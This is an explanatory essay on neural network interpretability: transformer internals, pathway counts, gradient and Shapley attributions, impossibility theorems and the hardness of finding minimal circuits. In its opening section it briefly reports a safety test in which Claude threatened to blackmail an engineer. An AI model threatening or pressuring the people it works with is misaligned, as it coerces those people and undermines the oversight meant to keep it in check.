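# Why neural network outputs are hard to trace to their inputs

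## What tracing an output means

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, the constants in that arithmetic, are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a passage of text and return a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

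When a neural network gives a strange or harmful answer, people want to know where the answer came from. A common reply is that nobody can tell, because the computation runs through too many layers to follow, no fixed set of neurons (the individual units within a layer) handles a given query, and nobody can trace a finished output back to its source.

Versions of this reply are common. Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM* attributes the difficulty to a "combinatorial explosion of possible paths through the model" and adds that identical inputs can yield different outputs. IBM's *What is black box AI?* describes developers who can see what enters and leaves a network but do not know what happens in the hidden layers between. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites a safety test with fictional emails in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Anthropic, which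 makes Claude, could not fully explain why. A consultancy and a software vendor are weak authorities on this, but researchers make related claims. Whether each part of the claim holds depends on what happens between prompt and answer.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is" and a language model continues with "Paris". The dominant design for language models is the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these models, sets out the transformer's arithmetic.

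The software first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Here, each of the five words is one token. The software then looks up each token's embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. These five lists are the starting values of the residual stream, which holds a running sum for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

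Each layer adds to the stream twice, and its attention heads go first. A head copies information from some token positions to others, with weights computed from the input. It multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v at each position. The weight that position t gives to position s is then

softmax over s of (qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result, after one more matrix, to position t. At the last position, over "is", some head might give most of its weight to "France" and copy information about France across.

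Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes every token position separately. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple function. The original transformer used ReLU, which returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. A second matrix turns all the activations into an update to the stream, so the block as a whole computes

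W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream at that position, σ is the simple function and the other symbols are parameters. MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts, according to Barez and colleagues, so one or several of them might supply the step from France to Paris.

A model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its attention weights and the set of neurons that output zero change. In that sense, no fixed pathway is used for every prompt. Running exactly the same prompt again repeats the same arithmetic and gives the same activations, apart from small variations in how servers run the model.

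Write aₖ for what the attention heads of layer k add and mₖ for what its MLP adds. After n layers the stream holds

hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where h₀ is the embedding. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a fixed input comes close to multiplying by a single number.) This looks like an itemised bill, and researchers do use it to split a result into contributions. The difficulty is that the items depend on one another. Layer 3 computes m₃ from everything that layers 1 and 2 added, and every later layer computes its own items from a stream that contains m₃. Strike out m₃ and the rest of the bill changes too.

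After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and a selection rule picks a token, often partly at random. That completes one forward pass. The software then appends "Paris" to the prompt and runs the network again for the next token, so a hundred-token answer takes about a hundred forward passes, each with the earlier output as part of its input. As the blogger segyges explains, every word of a machine-written poem therefore depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and all of the model's parameters.

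The explosion of paths that Deloitte describes occurs in this last stage, because each choice of word leads to different possible continuations. Once the answer is written, only one of those continuations has happened, and the text shows which one. The number of routes inside a single forward pass is a separate counting question.

Researchers who trace outputs often use the terms gradient, ablation and circuit. A gradient is a list of the rates at which an output, such as the logit for "Paris", would change if each input number, activation or parameter changed by a tiny amount. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. Fortune (2025) describes the method as removing chunks of the network and comparing its performance before and after. A circuit is a small part of the network's graph of components that reproduces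 a given behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or learned units within them, and its edges are the flows of information between nodes. Some researchers look for the circuit behind an ability, which they test on a set of prompts, while others look for the circuit behind a single answer.

### What an operator can record

Whoever runs a model can inspect everything in its forward pass. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain together with an electrode on every neuron. Anders Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) observes that every step of the computation is explicit and that an operator could in theory print it out. IBM is therefore wrong to describe developers as seeing only the outer layers, since they can also read the values in the inner ones. IBM's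 further claim, that developers may not know what a given combination of active neurons means, is better supported. Ordinary users can see less than developers, because a company that offers a model only as a service often gives them no access to activations.

The printout would be long. A model with 80 layers and 25,000 neurons in each MLP produces two million neuron activations per token, or ten million for the five words about France, not counting the attention weights. Computers handle that length well, but a worse problem is that the entries have no labels. An operator can look up the activation of neuron 14,207 in layer 31, find that it was 2.6, and still not know what it contributed or why. Quanta Magazine notes that such readings also don't show how the model will respond to a new prompt.

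Ordinary software is easier to trace. In a banking program, a variable might be named "balance", and a branch might run only when the balance falls below zero. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare that an engineer wrote every line of such a program, so anyone who wants to know why it did something can step through the lines and see which one ran. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a video game character who speaks a line because a person programmed it in. Amodei borrows a phrase from the researcher Chris Olah to describe systems like language models as "grown more than they are built". People choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the internal mechanisms emerge from those.

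A person can step through the network, just as they can step through the banking program, and see a multiplication at every step. But no programmer has divided the network's work into parts with one purpose each. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they are combined with others. One reason single neurons are like this is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activation.

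### Four questions about one answer

"Where did this come from?" can ask for quite different things, and the popular claim tends to run them together.

Tracing an output can mean finding which words of the prompt mattered. In the example, a plausible answer would give most of the credit to "capital" and "France" and little to "The". Input attribution methods assign this credit. They identify the inputs that matter but don't describe the computation that connects them to the output. Barez and colleagues also warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

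Someone else may want to know which internal parts did the computation, such as which heads moved information about France to the last position and which MLPs used it to raise the logit for "Paris". Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" only for work that both examines the model's internals and intervenes on them, for instance by ablation. A correlation between a neuron's activity and mentions of France would not meet that standard, because the neuron might be active without affecting the answer.

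Recovering the prompt from the output alone is a different task. The word "Paris" could complete a sentence about the capital of France, answer a question about the Eiffel Tower, or follow an instruction to print "Paris". An operator with a record of the forward pass doesn't need to recover the prompt, because the record begins with it.

Finally, the "source" can be the training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how a model's parameters, and hence its outputs, would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given passage. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's summary of that work, calls the approach top-down because it starts with behaviour and works back to causes, whereas the study of neurons and small circuits works from the bottom up. The result is a list of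 documents, which need not describe the computation inside the network.

The research statement closest to the popular claim comes from Grosse and colleagues, who wrote that any particular output is "consistent with many different pathways". They were explaining why it is hard to draw firm conclusions from a model's samples and probabilities alone, and by pathways they meant kinds of process, from plain memorisation to creative problem solving. Their statement concerns evidence from outside the model, so it does not imply that someone who can examine the activations would find it equally hard.

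Søgaard illustrates two of these senses with a doctor who diagnoses cancer. The doctor can point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the symptoms match those of earlier patients. The first explanation refers to the current case and the second to past experience, and the doctor could give either one without the other.

### Which properties make a network opaque

Søgaard bases two definitions on the same division. A network is inference-opaque if experts who examine it cannot explain, in general, why a given input leads to its output. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how its parameters resulted from its training data. Other writers have attributed this opacity to five properties of deep networks, and Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds easy to understand.

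The starting points are a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-else rules, and naive Bayes, a classifier that combines a separate probability for each input feature. If a small model of either type stays clear after a property is added to it, that property is not enough on its own to make a model opaque.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's main ground |
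|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No | Nobody can follow a million nested rules, but each probability in a large Naive Bayes model is still easy to compute |
| Continuity: values on a smooth scale | No | No | Small Naive Bayes models use continuous values and are clear |
| Nonlinearity: effects that do not simply add up | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear and clear |
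| Instrumentality: internal units without a defined meaning | No | No | Science uses hidden variables routinely, and small models that contain them are clear |
| Incrementality: training in small batches, in an order that matters | No | Yes | Even a network with two parameters depends on the order of its examples |

The argument about size uses the example of a film review classifier, which might call a short review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, and a longer review positive because eight outweigh four. As reviews get longer, the list of relevant words becomes too long for anyone to keep in mind, even though every word's weight is visible.

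As an example of nonlinearity, Søgaard chains two rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x exceeds 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result by four and adds three if the result exceeds 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A reader can work out by hand that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Longer chains become unreadable, but Søgaard attributes this to their size. By this account, the many layers in the popular claim matter only because they add computation and interactions.

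To the objection that real networks have all five properties at once, Søgaard replies that some networks lack nonlinear functions or use binary parameters, and that other learning methods combine size, instrumentality and incrementality but are not known for being opaque. Søgaard also found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and offers the bold hypothesis that none exists, but admits to having no proof that size is the only cause.

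The test shows that size is enough to make a model opaque, but it shows less about how much harder a network is to trace than a simpler model with the same number of parameters. As Søgaard grants, a reader can consider each input feature in Naive Bayes in isolation. Each layer's contribution in a transformer depends on the contributions before it, so a reader who takes the parts one at a time will get some of them wrong. Interdependence may not be necessary for opacity, but it plausibly makes a large network more opaque than a large Naive Bayes model.

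Both definitions also measure a network against what people can take in. Training-opacity lifts, in principle, for anyone who kept the complete training history, including the order of the batches. Inference-opacity calls for something smaller than the network that behaves like it, and Søgaard writes the search for such a stand-in as a minimisation:

Σ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀

The first term sums the discrepancy between the simplified model's output yᵃ and the original model's output yᵒ over many inputs i. The second counts the simplified model's nonzero parameters, and λ sets the weight of that count. A copy of the whole network would make the first term zero but would be no easier to understand than the original. Pruning can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss in performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000, far too many to read. Saliency maps,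 which assign one score to each part of the input, are short enough to read, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable.

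## Counting pathways from the equations

Anyone who has a network's equations can count the pathways through it without running it. The multiplication comes from skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of the network unchanged and add the block's output to it. A transformer's residual stream is a chain of such connections. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, derived the count for residual networks, a family of image classifiers built the same way. If y₀ enters the first block and f₁ is the function that the block computes, then

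y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

and after a second block

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

With two blocks, a signal can skip both, pass through either one alone, or pass through both, which makes four pathways. Each of those four can then skip a third block or pass through it, which makes eight. Every further block doubles the number, so L blocks give 2ᴸ pathways.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At one token position, a signal can go through one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, and can then go through the MLP or skip that. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and over the whole model

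(13 × 2)¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

or about 10¹⁷ pathways. The figure leaves out the choice of which earlier token a head copies from, which would make it larger still.

Most of these pathways are long. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows that in a network with L layers of H heads each, C(L, l) × Hˡ pathways pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to pick l layers out of L. For GPT-2 small, the formula implies that 38% of the pathways go through a head in every one of the 12 layers, and only one of the 13¹² pathways avoids heads altogether.

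### Adding up the pathways

If tracing an output meant visiting each pathway in turn, a computer that checked a billion a second would need three years for one token of GPT-2 small. Gradients make this unnecessary. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, start from a rule published in 1974: the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the pathways between them, and each pathway's term is the product of the derivatives along its steps. With two blocks and single numbers in place of lists, the rule gives

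(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′

The right-hand side has one term for each of the four pathways. With L blocks it would have 2ᴸ terms, but the left-hand side would have only L factors. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, works with the factors. It moves backwards from the output and reuses each intermediate result, so its running time grows with the number of connections, not pathways. In this sense, developers follow outputs backwards through every layer at each step of training.

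The total does not show which pathways contributed to it. An earlier method listed 40,000 pathways one by one in a two-layer network, but was impractical for larger networks. Du and colleagues modified backpropagation to keep the largest term instead of adding the terms up, which finds the strongest pathway in the same running time. They applied this to a six-layer version of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, using 670 sentences with a missing verb that had to agree with its subject. The strongest pathway from the subject ran mostly through skip connections until the last layer, where it went through attention.

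Terms in the sum can also cancel. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, identified groups of units that opposed the rest of the network's response to a change in the input. When Shu weakened such a group's response by 10%, the input change affected the output more, including for inputs not used to choose the group. A gradient near zero may therefore mean that little signal gets through, or that strong signals of opposite sign cancel.

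A more basic limit is that a gradient describes small changes, because it is the best straight-line approximation to the network around one input. Deleting a whole layer is not a small change. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) derives an estimate of the effect of deleting a layer from the same product of factors, with an error term that grows as the square of the layer's contribution.

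Because a network's blocks are nonlinear, splitting its output into separate pathway contributions requires a rule for dividing it between them. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 through a skip connection and −2 from an earlier block. It outputs max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, which depends on both signals together. Given the two signals separately, it would output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on LessWrong, proposed treating a transformer's output as a sum of pathway contributions, but its author withdrew the mathematics after a commenter pointed out the nonlinearity. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates the contributions with truncated Taylor series, which approximate a function by the first few terms of its expansion around a chosen point.

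### How the input selects a pathway

A network with two neurons is enough to show why the same output can come from different places:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y is 2. For the input (1, 3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so y is again 2. Each input activates a different neuron, but y is the same, so someone has to read h₁ and h₂ to tell which neuron was active. Trying to recover a prompt from an answer poses the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

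The example also shows that a gradient can fail to predict the effect of a large change. At (3, 1), y falls by one unit for each unit added to x₂. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5 lowers y to 1.5, which matches this slope. Raising x₂ from 1 to 5 would give −2 at the same slope, but the network outputs 2 because the first neuron has switched off and the second has switched on.

While the same neurons stay on, the network is a plain linear formula. It computes x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ whenever x₂ is larger. This holds for ReLU networks of any size. With D as a grid of numbers that has a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron and zeros everywhere else, an MLP with input h becomes

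W₂D(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and, once D is fixed, this contains nothing but multiplication by constants and addition. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) describes the result for a whole network: the on/off pattern of the neurons divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region the network applies a single linear map plus a constant. Pathways through inactive neurons carry nothing. Every input thus has a definite set of active pathways, and an input from another region can have a different set. The popular claim that no fixed set of neurons handles a query is right about queries in general and wrong about any particular one.

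Language models complicate this in two ways. Most of them use smoother functions than ReLU, so a neuron can be partly on. Their attention weights also change with the input. Replacing "France" with "Japan" in the earlier prompt can change both the information a head copies and the position it copies from.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, deal with the attention weights by running the model twice, recording the weights in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. In a transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens (again leaving out layer normalisation). *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to complete models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families by treating the multipliers that a model computes from its input as constants.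 For a given prompt, the resulting linear map reproduced the model's final list of numbers with an error of about one part in a million, while the ordinary gradient did not reproduce it.

So even a large language model has an almost exact linear description for each prompt. But each description holds only for its own prompt and takes the multipliers as given. It can show how much information from "France" reached the last position, but not why the heads attended to "France", which is often what people want to know.

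### How many pathways matter

Counting pathways gives each one equal weight, but most of them may hardly matter. The classic evidence is a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, whose main network sorted small photographs into ten classes and had 54 blocks, which gives 2⁵⁴ pathways.

Deleting one block removes half of the pathways. Veit and colleagues found that for nearly every block, this did not noticeably change accuracy, whereas deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one pathway in a thousand, yet the error rate rose only to around 20%, from about 6% for the intact network.

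Veit and colleagues then measured how much of the gradient pathways of each length carried to the input. For a given length, they picked that many blocks at random, sent the gradient through those blocks and through the skip connections everywhere else, and recorded how much reached the input. They took 1,000 measurements per length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as pathways got longer. More than 95% of the pathways pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But when they multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of pathways of that length, they found that nearly all of the gradient came from pathways through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all pathways.

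As a check, a new network was trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, which kept the pathways short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that training such a network does not need long pathways, but weaker evidence about tracing. The gradient measurements concern the signal that drives learning, averaged over many images, and don't identify the pathways behind the classification of one photograph. Also, 0.45% of the 2⁵⁴ pathways is still about 80 trillion pathways.

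A short pathway is also less simple than it sounds, because even a single block's output depends on what the earlier blocks added. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) measures this dependence in two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. It calculates the joint effect of a pair of blocks by subtracting the effect of each one alone from the effect of having both, and uses the same subtraction for larger groups. In both networks, the joint effects came mainly from medium-sized and large groups. Scaling down every block's contribution made the large groups matter less, but it also changed the predictions. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since these networks are much shallower than the 54-block network, but the newer result counts against reading "short pathways" as "few parts working together".

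Measurements in transformers are similarly mixed. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer boundary of a set of points, then tested samples of pathways grouped by length. Pathways through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long ones did little better than guessing. However, the pathways are not independent, because every head belongs to many of them.

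Elhage and colleagues found that, in a two-layer model without MLPs, pathways in which one head passes on content copied by another had little effect on the quality of predictions. But a head in the first layer can also influence where a head in the second layer attends. The model's most important mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next, relied on this influence. A count of only the pathways that carry content would leave out this connection between the heads.

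Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Layers in the first half strongly affected later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, but skipping them damaged the prediction of the current token by an amount comparable to skipping layers in the first half. The model did not use more of its depth on harder problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that the share of layers in effective use stays about the same in larger models, in models trained for long reasoning and on more difficult tasks.

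Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the middle layers of one small language model made small updates of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The researchers suggest that many layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel, which would produce both patterns, but they could not rule out other mechanisms and allow that groups of layers may serve different functions. If this explanation is right, most long pathways can be ignored, but a search for a single pathway behind "Paris" may still fail because many similar layers would contribute to that output.

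The total also depends on the choice of unit. GPT-2 small has about 17 million pathways if all the heads in a layer count as one block, 10¹⁷ if each head counts separately, and roughly 10⁵⁵ if each of the 3,072 neurons in every MLP does too. The model computes the same thing in all three cases. Training doesn't change the total, so a copy of GPT-2 small with random parameters has as many pathways as the trained model, even though it outputs gibberish. Training does change how the layers work together, which has to be measured in the trained network because the pathway count doesn't reflect it. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) tracks this change over the course of training by measuring how many layers must act jointly for a computation to exist.

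## Proofs and checks on input attribution

Someone who asks why a model answered "Paris" may only want to know which words of the prompt mattered, not which pathways the model used. Researchers have proved several limits on what input attribution methods can reveal about this. Some of these limits arise from reducing a model's behaviour to one number per input feature, such as a word or a pixel, so they hold even when the numbers are exact.

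### Four ways to assign credit

Let f(x) be the output of interest, such as the logit for "Paris", when the input x has p features x₁, …, xₚ. The simplest attribution is the gradient with respect to each feature:

∂f/∂xⱼ

The other three methods compare x with a baseline b, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image or a row of blank tokens. Single removal sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

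f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced by bⱼ)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It starts from the baseline and restores the features one at a time, in every possible order. Feature j's credit is the average change in the output at the moment when j comes back:

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of features that leaves out j, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. SHAP, a popular method based on this formula, averages the result over many baselines from the training data.

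Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

The methods need very different amounts of computation. One backward pass gives the gradient for all features, while removing features one at a time takes one extra run per feature. An exact Shapley value takes a run for every subset of the features, or 32 runs for the five tokens of "The capital of France is" and about 10¹⁵ for a 50-token prompt. Software therefore estimates it from a sample of subsets.

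### Two mechanisms with the same explanation

Two small functions show what the numbers can miss:

AND: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR: min(1, x₁ + x₂)

For inputs of 0 or 1, AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. Both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The table also includes a function that always outputs 1. Each cell gives the credit for x₁, then for x₂.

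| Function | Gradient | Single removal | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| OR | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Always 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Removing one input from AND lowers the output from 1 to 0, but removing one from OR changes nothing, because the other input is enough. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be restored. Restoring the second input raises the output from 0 to 1 in AND, and restoring the first does so in OR. Each input is first in one order and second in the other, so it gets half the credit in both functions. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the points (α, α). For AND, the gradient is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 after it, and for OR it is the reverse, so the average is one half for both.

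Words in a prompt can combine like the inputs to AND or OR. To get from "The capital of France is" to "Paris", a model needs both "capital" and "France", as in AND. If a longer prompt mentions France twice, one mention may be enough, as in OR. When two words each get half the credit, the scores don't show whether deleting one would change the answer.

Gradients and single removal do separate AND from OR, but they fail to separate OR from the function that ignores its inputs. A score for the pair of inputs would distinguish all three. The subtraction that *Do ResNets Route?* applied to pairs of blocks gives

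f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the constant function. But a 1,000-token prompt has about half a million pairs of tokens, and larger groups can interact too.

### Why attributions can do no better than guessing

Any method that treats the two inputs alike, and whose credits add up to the change in output from the baseline, must give one half each for both AND and OR. Many users regard that adding-up as a strength. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call it completeness:

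φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − f(b)

With several baselines, the average output over them replaces f(b). The theorem also requires the attribution method to be linear. If f is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, a linear method gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone. The Shapley value and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

With a single feature, completeness fixes the credit at f(x) − f(b) and leaves the method no choice. Take the functions

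f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

with a baseline of 0. At x = 1 both output 1, and at the baseline both output 0, so both get an attribution of 1. Yet f has a slope of 1 at that point, while g has a slope of 3 − 4x = −1. A positive attribution therefore doesn't tell a user whether to raise x or lower it to get a higher output.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves a short distance from its current value, and has two possibilities in mind, such as a rise and a fall. The baseline must put some weight outside that neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. For every rule that draws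 its conclusion from the attributions alone, it then follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour among models that have it, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting no such behaviour among models that lack it. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The proof constructs two models, one that rises near x and one that falls there. For each, it fixes the behaviour near x, then adjusts the slope further away until f(x) − f(b) equals the same chosen number, such as zero. The two models then have identical attributions, so a rule based only on the attributions must treat them alike. Because of linearity, the proof can do this for one feature at a time.

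This worst-case result covers a large family of models, and training might tend to produce the ones for which attributions work well. To look for signs of this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested how well attributions predicted, for individual outputs, whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The theory also supports using gradients for one narrow task, because they always show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

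The networks in these experiments were small, and the features in the image tests were single pixels, so the results are weak evidence about words in a prompt. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, although its authors expect it to hold for discrete features with more than a few values. If a token is either present or absent and acts independently of the others, a complete and linear method gives exactly the effect of removing it. In that case the problem with f and g disappears, but the one with AND and OR remains, because it arises even when every input is 0 or 1.

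Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model on many altered inputs. For a prompt, this could mean replacing "France" with "Japan" and reading the new logits. Four runs are enough to tell AND from OR. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, they change the feature at random n times and check whether the output changes by more than some threshold. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the user cares about output changes of 1% when the feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, the chance of missing a real dependence is then 0.6ⁿ, so five runs catch more than 90% of cases. For ten features that move together, catching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

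### Rankings across equally good models

A different impossibility arises when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance across a set of models. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set, and complete if it decides every pair. (This is unrelated to the completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns credits that add up.)

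Suppose two thermometers in the same room always agree, and models predict the heating bill from their readings. One model might use only thermometer A and another only thermometer B, and both would predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of the thermometers first, so no ranking can meet all three conditions.

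The general proof takes four lines and needs only two models that order a pair of features in opposite ways. Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof's practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree like this. The team found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their main example is a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and each can rank first in about half of the retrained copies. Averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but this method reports interchangeable features as tied.

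The theorem does not affect the attributions of any single model. Someone who asks why a deployed model answered "Paris" is asking about one set of parameters, so it doesn't matter whether a retrained copy would have relied on other words. But a lender who tells an applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal has a problem if training on the same data with a different random seed would have produced another reason. The theorem also calls a ranking "faithful" if it agrees with the attribution scores, so a ranking based on the equal scores for AND and OR would count as faithful.

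### Finding the smallest explanation

A researcher can look for the smallest part of a network that is enough to produce the output, instead of scoring every feature. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how hard this search is. It calls a circuit sufficient for an input if the circuit gives the same output as the whole network on that input, and asks whether a network contains a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons.

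They proved that this question is NP-hard. An algorithm that answered it quickly for every network would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The proof translates one of those problems into a network. In the clique problem, the input is a list of who knows whom, and the task is to decide whether some k people all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one neuron per person, one per acquaintance and two more. They set the weights so that a sufficient circuit of

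k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exists exactly when such a group of k people does. For a group of four, the circuit has six neurons for the acquaintances, four for the people and the two extra ones, twelve in all. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit in every network could therefore quickly find such groups.

The question is also NP-hard for circuits that must match the network on every possible input. Even approximately, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Similar results hold for explanations in terms of inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is computationally hard to find a small input change that alters a network's answer. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that using a second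 network to screen out unrealistic inputs leaves the worst-case difficulty of such searches in the same complexity class.

These proofs rule out a fast method that works for every network. They don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases, because the proofs use networks built to encode puzzles. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that workable methods will have to use extra knowledge of a network's structure or restrict its design.

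A researcher may also be content with a circuit that isn't the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They use a toy network that combines six components by XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁

v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂

v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, so the whole network outputs x₂. Each circuit in the table also outputs x₂.

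| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

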